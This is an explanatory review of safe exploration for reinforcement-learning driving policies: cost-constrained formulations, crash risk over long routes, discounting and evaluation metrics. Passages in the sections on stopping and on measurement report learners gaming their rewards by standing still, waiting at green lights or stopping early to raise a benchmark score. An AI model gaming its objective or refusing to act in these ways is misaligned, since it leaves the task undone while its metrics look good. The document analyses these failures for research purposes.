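# Exploration safety in long-distance decision-making for learning-based autonomous driving

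## What does it mean for a driving system to explore, and when is exploration safe?

Learning-based autonomous driving replaces some or all of the hand-written rules in a self-driving vehicle with a neural network that learns from data. One way to train the network is reinforcement learning, in which it controls a vehicle, usually a simulated one, and improves from the results. To improve, it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In traffic, some of these actions lead to collisions. Exploration is safe if it keeps that harm within a stated limit during training, not just afterward. Most of the research uses simulators, so its collision counts are for simulated traffic rather than real roads.

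The main alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation learning, in which the network copies recorded driving and needs no trials. In *MetaDrive*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) trained an imitation baseline on 36,000 recorded steps of human driving, and no vehicle had to move during training, even in simulation. When the network later drives, however, small errors add up until the vehicle reaches a position that the recordings do not cover, where the copied behaviour gets worse. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that recordings also consist mostly of ordinary driving and seldom include a recovery from danger. Reinforcement learning can fill such gaps, but it needs trials to do so.

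### One decision, step by step

A learner might be driving in the middle lane of a three-lane highway at 72 km/h, or 20 metres a second, 40 metres behind a car going half as fast. The gap closes at 10 metres a second, so the two cars will collide in four seconds if nothing changes. The learner can brake or move into the left lane, where another car is coming up from behind.

The network receives an observation, which is a list of numbers. Xuemin Hu, Pan Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, use a list of 49. Thirty are distances from a simulated lidar (a laser scanner) with a range of 50 metres, nine describe the vehicle's own speed, heading and position on the road, and ten give the distance to checkpoints along the route. An observation doesn't include the full state of the traffic. For example, the lidar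 can detect the car behind in the left lane, but not whether its driver will slow down.

The policy, here the network itself, turns the observation into an action, which consists of one number for steering and one for acceleration or braking. The simulator then advances one step and returns a reward for progress and a cost for harm. Xuemin Hu and colleagues give one point for each metre of forward progress and up to a tenth of a point per step for speed. They subtract a little for steering and swerving, add 10 for reaching the destination and subtract 5 for leaving the lane. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, holding 72 km/h earns about 2.1 points a step before those deductions, and braking to 36 km/h earns about half that, so the lane change looks better on reward alone. Collisions count only toward the cost, which is 1 when the vehicle hits something or leaves its lane.

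After many such steps, the algorithm updates the policy. By then, a second network has learned to predict how much reward usually follows from a given position. If a lane change brought more reward than predicted, the update makes lane changes more likely in similar positions, and less likely if it brought less. The algorithm that Xuemin Hu and colleagues build on, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how much one update can change those probabilities, so that a single lucky batch of drives does not drastically alter the policy. The cycle of driving and updating then repeats, for ten million steps in their training runs. Researchers call each simulated drive, from the start until arrival, failure or a time limit, an episode.

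### Where the randomness comes in

Suppose braking is the first action a policy finds that works behind a slow car. If the policy always chooses the best action it has found so far, it will brake behind every slow car and never learn that overtaking can earn a higher reward. Choosing the best action found so far is called exploitation, and reinforcement learning has to balance it against exploration.

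A learning-based driving system explores by choosing its actions partly at random. Its policy outputs a probability distribution over steering and acceleration, for instance a bell curve for each, and the vehicle carries out an action sampled from that distribution. Most samples may keep the vehicle in its lane and slow it down, but occasionally one steers it left. The narrower the curves, the less the actions vary, until the vehicle does nearly the same thing every time.

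A randomly sampled steering command to the left may not lead to a lane change, because the next sample, a fraction of a second later, may point to the right. The vehicle then wobbles in its lane without ever testing the left one. *CarPlanner* (2025) notes that exploration can be inconsistent when a system learns directly on steering, throttle and brake, because the commands come so fast. Some planners therefore choose a short path at each decision instead of one command. Longer paths make trials more coherent, but they also make the vehicle less reactive to other traffic and leave fewer decisions to learn from.

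Another way to address the problem is to have the learner choose among whole manoeuvres. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, 2019) gives its highway learner twelve actions, each combining one of four speed choices (maintain, accelerate, brake, brake hard) with one of three lane choices (keep, left, right). With a small probability the learner takes one of the twelve at random, so a single random pick can start a complete lane change, including a senseless one. The paper gives the example of a highway with concrete blocks along the right-hand side, where a learner exploring at random may have to hit the blocks several times before it learns not to steer right from the right-most lane. Some danger remains after the random picks stop, because a neural network only approximates the value of each action, and even a trained one will occasionally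 assign the highest value to an unsafe manoeuvre.

### Writing the limit down

The standard formulation of driving well within a limit on harm is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Dong Hu, Chao Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, write the problem in its usual form, which comes to this with the sums spelled out:

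$$\text{choose } \pi \text{ to maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\,]\quad\text{while keeping}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\cdots\,]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, d is the limit, and r and c are the reward and cost at each step, which both depend on the state and action at that step. The symbol 𝔼 is the average over many drives with the policy π. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes each later step count for less than the one before. At 0.99, the value Xuemin Hu and colleagues use, a collision ten steps ahead counts about 90% as much as a collision now, and one much further ahead counts very little.

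Because this formula limits only the average cost, a policy can satisfy it and still be unsafe on a real road. In the MetaDrive benchmark, Li and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to every step in which the vehicle is in a collision, and they set the limit for a drive at 1. A policy that averages one collision step per drive is therefore within the limit.

The cost also stays at zero until harm happens. Xuemin Hu and colleagues get an earlier warning by using fixed rules on speed, heading and time to collision to divide all states into feasible ones, which carry no danger, and infeasible ones, where danger is imminent or already present. Suppose, for illustration, that a state is feasible only if the time to collision is more than three seconds. The learner behind the slow car starts in a feasible state, with four seconds to collision. If it neither brakes nor steers, one second later the gap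 is 30 metres, the time to collision is three seconds and the state is infeasible, though the cost is still zero. The rules can also miss danger. For example, a stretch of the left lane may satisfy all of them just before the driver behind decides to speed up.

### Three meanings of "safe"

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the field's goal as achieving high reward while satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment. Many algorithms guarantee less, and it helps to distinguish three kinds of guarantee.

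The weakest form of safety requires only a safe final policy, one whose average cost is under the limit by the end of training. The learner may have rammed a slow car several hundred times before it learned to overtake. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only once learning has converged, and may break the limit before then. In a simulator, these violations use up only computing time.

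Safety during training is a stricter requirement because every policy the learner uses, from the first episode on, has to respect the limit. In Li and colleagues' plots of cost during training, a learner that only counted collisions as negative reward needed little experience but went through a peak of collisions. Another version, with a Lagrange multiplier (a weight on the cost that rises while the learner exceeds the limit), improved while staying within the limit.

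A guarantee for every episode requires prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues point out that without it no policy can count as certainly safe, because any action might have any result. Their method assumes a rough model of how the system moves, with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that keeps to the limit under every version of the model within that bound. For the learner behind the slow car, such a starting policy might be to brake early every time. It would start overtaking only as the data narrowed down what the vehicle and the traffic can do. The guarantee covers the expected cost of each episode and holds with high probability, so it does not rule out a collision in any particular drive.

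The strictest safety requirement is that the vehicle never enters an unsafe state. Xuemin Hu and colleagues call a policy feasible only if every state up to the end of the drive is feasible. Traffic is usually too unpredictable to guarantee this, so a common compromise requires the vehicle to stay in a safe set of states for the whole drive with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this requirement and the limit on expected cost as two cases of one general problem, but the same driving can meet one and fail the other. For example, a learner that clips another car for a single step in every drive has an average cost of 1 per drive, and so does a learner that drives cleanly nine times out of ten and scrapes along a barrier for ten steps on the tenth. Both meet the MetaDrive limit, but the first leaves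 the safe set on every drive and the second on only one drive in ten.

How strict the safety constraints on exploration should be depends on where the learning takes place. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard guarantees where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a collision in autonomous driving, and softer penalties for exploration in simulation. Hard guarantees require an accurate model and tolerance for over-cautious behaviour. Guaranteeing that the lane change in the example is safe would require knowing the worst the car behind could do. If that car could accelerate hard, the learner would stay behind the slow car.

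### How long is "long-distance"?

Much of the work uses three simulators. MetaDrive (Li and colleagues) can assemble an unlimited number of road maps from blocks such as straights, curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections, and it gives up realistic images to run faster. CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) is an open-source simulator of city driving with configurable sensors and weather. SMARTS (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2020) focuses on interactions among many road users, such as merges and unprotected left turns.

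Much reinforcement learning research for driving has dealt with single manoeuvres, such as a lane change or a left turn across traffic. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, found that most learners were still limited to short-range, reactive control. Many could avoid collisions and keep their lane but could not steer towards a given destination. So "long-distance" often means little more than a drive over several road sections.

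Some papers call a task long-distance without giving a length. Xuemin Hu and colleagues report "higher exploration performance in long-distance decision-making tasks" in their abstract but state no route length. Their reward gives one point per metre and 10 for arriving, and it levels off at about 350 points per drive, which suggests, as a rough estimate, routes of a little over 300 metres. Dong Hu and colleagues call a route long-distance because of what it contains: intersections with and without signals, a roundabout and a merge onto a highway. On that route their policy controls only acceleration, and the simulator's routing logic handles lane changes. Behind the slow car, such a learner would explore when and how hard to brake, but not whether to overtake.

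Benchmarks give figures for route length, but papers don't agree on which routes to call long. *CLEAR* (2026) describes the routes in Longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark, as long, while *PlanT 2.0* (2025) calls them "medium-length". *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) describes a set of CARLA routes whose "long" version starts at one kilometre. MetaDrive tasks usually measure length in road blocks, as in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026).

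| Benchmark | Routes | Length of a drive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive (CARLA) | 220 | 150 m on average | *PlanT 2.0* |
| Town05 Short (CARLA) | 10 | 100–500 m, 3 intersections | *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* |
| Town05 Long (CARLA) | 10 | 1–2 km, 10 intersections | *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* |
| Longest6 v2 (CARLA) | 36 | about 1.5 km on average | *PlanT 2.0* |
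| CARLA 2.0 validation routes | 20 | 12.4 km on average | *PlanT 2.0* |
| MetaDrive Easy, Medium, Hard | generated | 3, 5 or 7 blocks, at most 1,000 steps | *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* |

The longest average in the table is about eighty times the shortest. Even knowing which benchmark a study used is not enough to tell how far the vehicle drove. The routes in CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0 average more than 10 km, but *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) tested on 400-metre pieces of them, each starting 100 metres before a planned traffic event, because a full test would have taken over a month with the computers available.

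## Why is exploration more dangerous on a long drive?

A long drive has more moments when something can go wrong, so a learner is more likely to crash on it than on a short one, even if it drives equally well on both. Learning is also harder on a long drive, because the learner gets few trials on the last part of the route and may have to connect a collision with a choice it made a minute earlier.

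### More steps, more chances to crash

Suppose an exploring learner has the same small chance p of crashing at every step, whatever happened before. It gets through one step with probability 1 − p, and through T steps in a row with probability (1 − p) to the power T. The chance of at least one crash is the remainder:

$$P(\text{crash within } T \text{ steps}) = 1-(1-p)^T$$

If the chance of a crash at each step is p = 0.001, the chance of at least one crash is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. At 72 km/h and a tenth of a second per step, the vehicle covers 2 metres a step, so these are drives of 200 metres and 2 kilometres. Over 10 kilometres, the chance exceeds 99%.

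A long drive is, however, no more dangerous per kilometre than a short one. Ten drives of 200 metres carry the same risk as one of 2 kilometres, and ten million training steps at this value of p produce about 10,000 crashes no matter how researchers divide them into drives. A rate per kilometre is often the fairer way to compare two policies. In the first CARLA tests, Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported the average distance between infractions for this kind of comparison.

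The objection doesn't apply to a limit on the whole drive. To keep the chance of a crash at 10% when a drive grows from 100 steps to 1,000, the learner has to cut its risk per step by a factor of ten. A cost limit of 1 per drive, as in MetaDrive, also gets stricter as routes get longer. The objection also assumes that p is constant along the route, which is unlikely if the learner has practised the beginning far more than the end.

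Safety guarantees can weaken even faster as a drive gets longer. One approach starts from a base policy whose chance of breaking a safety rule has a known upper bound, and lets the learner depart from that policy by a limited ratio α. In *SPoRt* (2025), the new policy's bound is the old bound multiplied by α for every step of the episode. In the paper's experiment, the learner had to reach a target within a time limit while avoiding unsafe states. The experiment used α = 1.246 and cut the maximum episode from 100 steps to 21. The old bound grows about a hundredfold over 21 steps, and would grow more than three billion times over 100. Even for 21 steps, the bound was allowed to reach 1, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The true risk may be much lower than this worst case, but a learner that needs a useful guarantee on a long drive has to stay very close to the base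 policy, so it can explore very little.

### The end of the route gets the fewest trials

In many training set-ups, a collision ends the drive. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule for a reinforcement learner tested on CARLA routes of 1 to 2 kilometres. Suppose that half of the attempts that start each kilometre complete it, which means a collision risk of about 0.0014 per 2-metre step. Of 1,024 attempts on a ten-kilometre route, 512 reach the second kilometre, two reach the tenth and one completes it. About half of the kilometres attempted are first kilometres. If the route's only roundabout is in the tenth kilometre, the learner has two attempts from which to learn roundabouts.

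As the policy improves, more attempts get further, so the learner keeps reaching road sections where it has little experience. The clumsy early phase of exploration happens once on a short route, but on a long one parts of it can recur at each new kind of road, when the learner may already be driving fast.

Some simulators let the drive continue after a collision. In experiments by Xuemin Hu and colleagues, PPO without a safety constraint had an average cost of about 15 per drive, so many of its drives must have continued after the first collision or lane departure. Continuing gives the learner more data on the later sections of the drive, but a real car could seldom drive on after a serious crash.

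A simulator can also start a drive anywhere. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts every episode with the vehicle at a random point in a small CARLA town. *DeFIX* (2022) first lets an imitation-trained system drive the routes, picks a place where it got stuck, and starts the reinforcement learner 3 to 10 metres from there. *D'BEAST* (2026) instead uses a six-stage curriculum, from a straight road to a loop with a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, although the full loop is only 232 metres long.

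Researchers who train driving models by imitation often cut long routes into pieces. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) split CARLA routes with about 100 traffic scenarios each into short single-scenario routes. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) also uses short single-scenario routes and generates more than 100,000 of them.

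Cutting long drives into short segments solves the shortage of data but can hide the consequences of a choice. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on segments of fixed length can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data. The result concerns learning from recorded data without new trials. As an illustration, suppose a vehicle in the left lane has to take an exit on the right in one kilometre. Staying left looks as good as moving right in a 400-metre segment that ends before the vehicle has to cut across two lanes at the last moment.

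### Early choices and late collisions

Even a learner that trains on the whole route has trouble connecting early choices with their later consequences, because the discount factor gives later events less weight. The table shows how much a future collision counts in the value of the present choice, for a discount factor of 0.99 and the same step length and speed as before.

| Steps until the collision | Time | Distance | Weight |
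|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 second | 20 m | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 200 m | 0.37 |
| 300 | 30 seconds | 600 m | 0.049 |
| 600 | 1 minute | 1.2 km | 0.0024 |

The learner can still learn to brake just before a collision late in the drive, because it also trains on those states, where the weight is close to 1. But the link between an early choice and a late collision is weaker. In the exit example, the learner may keep getting better at cutting across two lanes without ever learning to change lanes earlier.

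The direct signal fades faster than the table suggests. When PPO compares results with its prediction network's output, it usually reduces the weight of later surprises by a second factor on top of the discount. Li and colleagues set this factor to 0.95 in the MetaDrive benchmark. Together, the two factors shrink a surprise by about 6% at each step, leaving about 0.2% of it after 100 steps. The rest of the information has to travel back through the prediction network, which learns to predict trouble shortly before the collision, then a little earlier, and so on.

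A higher discount factor would give later collisions more weight. At 0.999, a collision 600 steps away would count 55% as much as one now. But the network would then have to predict traffic much further ahead, which is harder. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that a lower discount factor can make learning more stable and more pessimistic, but is not a solution when the task is long and rewards are rare. A factor of 0.99 is still used in practice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) combines it with steps of an eighth of a second, so a collision nine seconds away counts less than half as much as one now.

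*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of length in an artificial task. The learner moves along a chain of 256 to 4,096 states. In each state, the correct action moves it one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. As the chains got longer, a standard method that corrects each prediction using the prediction for the next step got worse faster than a version that looked 64 steps ahead. A shortage of data near the end could not explain this, because the training data covered the whole chain evenly, and the task used no discounting. Each prediction picks up errors from the later prediction used to correct it, and looking 64 steps ahead makes this happen 1/64 as often. Learned world models can accumulate errors in a similar way when they predict many steps in a row.

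Park and colleagues tested four standard methods on four long simulated robot tasks, using up to a billion recorded steps. No method solved all four tasks, even with larger networks. The experiments used recorded data, so they don't measure harm during exploration, but they suggest that more data alone won't make a long task easy.

However, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) proved in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* that if the total reward per episode stays between 0 and 1, the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy can grow as slowly as a power of the logarithm of the episode length. Other researchers had conjectured that the number must grow much faster. The method pieces together steps from earlier episodes to simulate how a new policy would perform. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity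 in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites several later papers that improve on the result.

The proof covers problems with a limited number of states, and that number affects the bound far more than the number of steps does. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the bound's main length term by four, while doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by about 32. A long drive on an empty, uniform highway might therefore need few extra trials, but adding a roundabout, a ramp and a merge to the route adds states. The bound also limits the number of episodes rather than collisions, so an algorithm could satisfy it and still crash in most of those episodes.

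### When braking comes too late

Some collisions are already certain before the vehicle touches anything. The top speed in the experiments of Xuemin Hu and colleagues is 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres a second. If the brakes slow the vehicle by 7 metres per second every second, an assumed value for hard braking on a dry road, the stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{22.2^2}{2\times 7}\approx 35\ \text{metres}$$

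and stopping takes a little over three seconds. Now suppose that a stationary car is 30 metres ahead, with traffic in the lane to the left and a barrier to the right. If the vehicle brakes as hard as it can, it still hits the car at about 31 km/h. Steering left or right leads to a different collision. Every available action ends in a crash, yet the cost so far is zero.

Exploration can carry a vehicle into such a state quickly. With a lidar range of 50 metres, a vehicle at 80 km/h has about 15 metres to spare when it first detects the stationary car. It covers that distance in two thirds of a second, so six or seven exploratory steps without braking use up the margin. At 50 km/h the stopping distance is 14 metres, so the vehicle has about 2.6 seconds to spare.

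The learner also learns little from what it does after the point of no return, since no action would have avoided the crash. It has to trace the crash back to the last moment when braking would have prevented it. At a tenth of a second per step, that moment is about 32 steps earlier and still has a discount weight of 0.73, so this is manageable. Tracing the cause is harder if the mistake was entering a narrow, fast stretch of road a minute before.

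Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that before a safe learner acts, it has to check both the next state and whether the action will force it into danger later. Checking every possible sequence of actions is infeasible. With nine actions at each step, as in *D'BEAST*, there are 59,049 sequences of five steps and about 7 × 10²³ sequences of 25, not counting the other drivers' choices.

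Looking further ahead can also reduce performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) varied how far ahead a learned safety check looked, using simulated robots on flat and uneven ground. A one-step check failed more often under strong disturbances. A 50-step check could be over-cautious, which lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate. A 25-step check worked most consistently. The best number of steps for a car would depend on its speed and step length.

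### Rare collisions and low estimates

To stay within a cost limit, many learners use a cost critic, a network that predicts future cost. Most steps incur no cost, so early in training a critic can fit nearly all its data by predicting near-zero cost everywhere. Li, Kooij and Spaan give a related warning in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) that critics that reuse old data tend to underestimate total cost, and that early estimates may be too unreliable to control the harm.

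The shortage of data near the end of a route makes this worse. In the ten-kilometre example, two attempts out of 1,024 reach the last kilometre, and each has an even chance of crashing there. There is a one-in-four chance that both survive, in which case the data contain no crashes on a stretch where half of all attempts crash.

### Learners that stop

A learner can also be too careful. If it stops in the second kilometre and never moves on, it collects no data on the remaining eight, just as if it had crashed. Excessive caution is harder to correct than recklessness because a learner that avoids a danger it has overestimated gets no new evidence about it. If it had underestimated the danger, a collision would sooner or later have revealed the error.

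Whether a learner scores better by standing still depends on the reward. Jaeger and colleagues give their learner one point for each percent of the route and subtract one point for a collision, which also ends the drive. They note that this penalty has to be small enough that the learner still sets off. If a beginner drives 30 metres of a 1.5-kilometre route and then crashes, it earns 2 points and loses 1, which is better than the zero it would get for standing still. With a penalty of 10, it would do better to stay put. On a 12.4-kilometre route, the same 30 metres earn only about a quarter of a point, so even a penalty of 1 makes standing still the better choice. A reward that works on short routes may therefore produce a learner that doesn't drive on long ones.

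Jaeger and colleagues saw this kind of failure with an older reward that adds up separate terms for speed, position and orientation. When they increased the data per update from 256 steps to 1,024, the learner settled into not driving on many routes, because a vehicle standing correctly in its lane still earned the position and orientation rewards. Its driving score was 2 out of 100 instead of 34. Some learners trained with the same reward waited at green lights because they earned points for standing still at the next red.

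A limit on cost can have a similar effect. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2024) tested a learner that uses a Lagrange multiplier to stay under a cost limit. In a simulated arena of 4 by 4 metres with eight hazards, a simple wheeled robot trained this way collided in 3.5% of runs but reached its goal in only 54%. The paper attributes the low collision rate to the robot's tendency to stay in place. The evidence from driving is weaker. In the MetaDrive tests of Xuemin Hu and colleagues, PPO's success rate was 71% without a cost limit and 63% with one, but this difference is smaller than the variation between groups of test drives.

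Even a benchmark can reward stopping. CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0 multiplied the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for every infraction. Zimmerlin and colleagues showed that the penalties compound with distance just as the risk of a crash does. If I is the average penalty factor per kilometre, the expected score after a share x of a route of L kilometres is roughly

$$100\,x\,I^{\,xL}$$

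Driving further raises x but shrinks the second factor. On a long enough route, the score peaks after −1/ln I kilometres, which is 1.18 kilometres for their system (I = 0.43). When they made the vehicle stop after 1.5 kilometres on routes averaging 12.4, its score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, while the share of the route it completed fell from 69% to 11%. This system had learned by imitation, and its designers programmed it to stop. A reinforcement learner with this score as its reward could learn to stop early without being programmed to. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes the revised formula in Leaderboard 2.1, which divides by one plus a weighted count of infractions. Under this formula, driving further always raises the expected score if infractions occur at a steady rate.

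### What happens when researchers vary the length?

Few experiments vary only the length of a drive, even though *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists long-horizon planning among the field's open problems. Angulo and colleagues come close to doing this with a simulated car in narrow corridors. The goal is 10 to 20 metres away with at most one turn in the easier tasks, and 20 to 30 metres away with two turns in the harder ones.

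| Method | Success, 10–20 m | Success, 20–30 m | Collisions, 10–20 m | Collisions, 20–30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost limit | 80% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Cost limit with a Lagrange multiplier | 81% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Limit on the probability of a violation | 87% | 33% | 2% | 21% |
| Cost limit plus intermediate goals | 92% | 84% | 1% | 2% |

The paper attributes the collapse of the cost-limited learner partly to its safety constraint, which leaves it too little room to explore. But the learner without a limit also collapsed, so the constraint can't fully explain the result. The longer distance, the extra turn or both made the task too hard for either learner to solve by trial and error. Zero collisions and zero arrivals are consistent with vehicles that stood still or ran out of time. Intermediate goals prevented most of the decline, which suggests that lacking a way to reach distant goals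 hurt the learners more than limits on risk did.

In tests by Zimmerlin and colleagues, versions of their system completed 96% to 99% of the distance on single-scenario pieces. The final system completed 50% of the distance on full routes in the same simulated town, which had about 100 scenarios each. Simple compounding could account for much of this drop. If each scenario had a 1% to 2% chance of ending the drive, the vehicle would complete 43% to 63% of a route on average. The comparison is rough because the mix of scenarios differs and the final system combines several improvements.

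*PlanT 2.0*, another imitation-trained system, scored 92 on routes of 150 metres, 75 on routes of about 1.5 kilometres and 29 on routes of 12.4 kilometres. The traffic scenarios differ between the benchmarks and the last score uses a different formula, so the decline may not be due to route length alone.

Reinforcement learners can improve on longer routes with enough practice. When Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million steps to 300 million and used more data per update, their learner completed 82% of the 1-to-2-kilometre routes, up from 63%. In a simulator, the extra practice takes a week on one server. A direct test would change only the length of the drive and count the collisions during training, but none of these experiments does that. MetaDrive would suit such a test because researchers could lengthen its routes by adding more blocks of the same kind.

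## How is exploration performance measured?

Exploration performance has no agreed definition. Xuemin Hu and colleagues claim to improve it but give no formula under that name. Their closest measure is the feasible state rate, the share of sampled states that their rules classify as free of danger, which they use to "quantify the exploration space of the vehicle". They also attribute the failure of learners with a cost limit to arrive to reduced exploration, so they treat the success rate as a sign of how well a learner explored. The table defines these two measures and the others in common use.

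| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Success rate | drives that reach the destination ÷ all drives |
| Episode cost | total cost of all drives ÷ number of drives |
| Episode reward | total reward of all drives ÷ number of drives |
| Route completion | distance completed along the route ÷ length of the route |
| Infractions per 100 km | 100 × number of infractions ÷ kilometres driven |
| Unsafe events in training | collisions and road departures, added up over all training steps |
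| Cost rate | total cost during training ÷ number of training steps |
| Feasible state rate | feasible states ÷ all states sampled in a round of training |
| State coverage | different kinds of state visited ÷ all kinds of state |

Researchers often take the first five measures from tests run after training, with exploration switched off. For example, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, test their driving policies without random sampling, so the vehicle always responds to the same observation in the same way. Such tests measure what the learner gained from exploring, but not how much harm it caused while exploring.

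### Arrivals, costs and rewards

A vehicle can have a high success rate without driving safely. Xuemin Hu and colleagues count a drive as a success if the vehicle arrives, even if it hit something earlier. In their test of sharp left turns, PPO without a cost limit arrived every time, with an average cost of 3.70 per drive. The Bench2Drive benchmark defines success more strictly. Zimmerlin and colleagues explain that a route is a success only if the vehicle completes it without any infraction. Their system had an average driving score of 84 out of 100 on that benchmark but a success rate of only 67%. The stricter measure ignores severity, as *PlanT 2.0* notes, so running a stop sign and hitting a pedestrian each count as one failure.

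Episode cost does measure harm, but its unit differs between papers. A collision costs 1 in the experiments of Xuemin Hu and colleagues and 10 in those of Li, Kooij and Spaan. Average cost also doesn't show how harm is spread across drives. Tetteh and Fleming add a violation rate, which is the share of drives whose cost exceeds the limit, and a catastrophe rate, which is the share whose cost exceeds four times the limit. Their limit is 25, so a drive with a cost of 20 counts toward neither rate. The MetaDrive benchmark used a limit of 1.

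The episode cost also differs from the quantity limited in the CMDP formula, because the formula discounts later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision 300 steps into a drive adds 1 to the episode cost but only about 0.05 to the discounted total. A policy could stay within the CMDP limit and still have a high episode cost if most of its collisions come late.

Episode reward depends on the weights that the designers chose. Xuemin Hu and colleagues give arrival the same reward as 10 metres of driving and subtract nothing for a collision, so the episode reward can rise while the vehicle crashes more often. Readers also cannot compare rewards across papers. Hu and colleagues' best learner levelled off at about 350 per drive in MetaDrive. In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a highest value of 53.4 in the same simulator, but with different roads and a different reward.

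Route completion counts partial drives, but because it is a percentage, it doesn't show how far the vehicle drove. A vehicle that completes half of a 12.4-kilometre route has driven about four times as far as one that completes all of a 1.5-kilometre route.

### Harm during training

To measure safe exploration, researchers have to count the harm done while the vehicle is still learning. Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed the cost rate for this purpose in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early set of standard tests for safe exploration:

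$$\text{cost rate}=\frac{c_1+c_2+\cdots+c_T}{T}$$

Here T is the number of steps since training began. Early collisions stay in the sum however good the final policy is.

Li, Kooij and Spaan instead count unsafe events over 512,000 training steps, leaving out the first 5,120, which are probably among the most dangerous. In their overtaking task, this count showed a difference between two learners that was not visible in the test results. The learners had 97 and 99 collisions in 2,000 test drives, but 3,215 and 1,665 unsafe events during training, or about 6.3 and 3.3 per 1,000 steps.

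Another measure is the share of training drives without a collision, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* reports. For a plain learner that had to merge onto a highway, this share was zero, while 97.3% of its test drives were free of collisions. A lower share in training makes sense because the learner takes random actions then. But exactly zero is hard to explain, since a policy that ended up so good should have completed some of the later training drives without a collision. The paper also describes the same column as a number of collisions in one place, so the figure deserves some caution.

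This share also depends on the length of the drives. An episode in that study lasts at most 40 seconds at up to 10 metres a second, so a drive covers no more than 400 metres. One of the other learners completed 91.4% of its training drives without a collision. If every 400 metres carried the same risk, about 41% of 4-kilometre drives would be free of collisions.

### A parked car scores 100%

A learner can improve all of these training measures, and also its feasible state rate, by driving less. Suppose a round of training contains 20,000 states, the batch size that Xuemin Hu and colleagues use, and the car spends all of them parked at the side of the road. It isn't speeding, it points along the road and it isn't closing in on anything, so every state is feasible and the rate is 100%, even though the car has visited only one place and tried no manoeuvres.

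A second car drives the whole kilometre 20 times at 10 metres a second, which takes 1,000 steps per drive. In each drive it spends one second, or ten steps, too close to the car in front. In total, 200 of its 20,000 states are infeasible, so its rate of feasible states is 99% and the parked car scores better.

The feasible state rate therefore measures how safe the visited states are, not how many different states the learner visited. The rate rises when the learner explores more carefully, but also when it explores less, so a rising curve during training could have either cause.

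State coverage measures the variety directly. If researchers divide the road into 100 cells of 10 metres each, the parked car has visited one cell and the second car all 100. The cells also need to account for lane and speed, because otherwise a car that always follows the traffic in the middle lane would visit every cell. With three lanes and four speed ranges, there would be 1,200 cells, and that car might visit little more than 100 of them.

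Dividing the states more finely soon becomes impractical. Xuemin Hu and colleagues use an observation made up of 49 numbers. Splitting each into just a high and a low half gives 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, cells, and a learner could visit only a tiny fraction of them, so someone has to decide which differences matter for driving. Qu and colleagues looked at kinds of events instead. Only 2,896 of the 21,287 collisions they analysed in their training data involved a pedestrian, and they added simulated drives in which pedestrians step in front of the vehicle.

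A count of cells also treats one visit like a thousand. Entropy takes the frequency of visits into account:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the share of samples that fall in cell i, and e^H gives an effective number of cells. If a car spends 99% of its time in one cell and splits the rest evenly among the other 99, it has visited all 100 cells, but the effective number is about 1.1.

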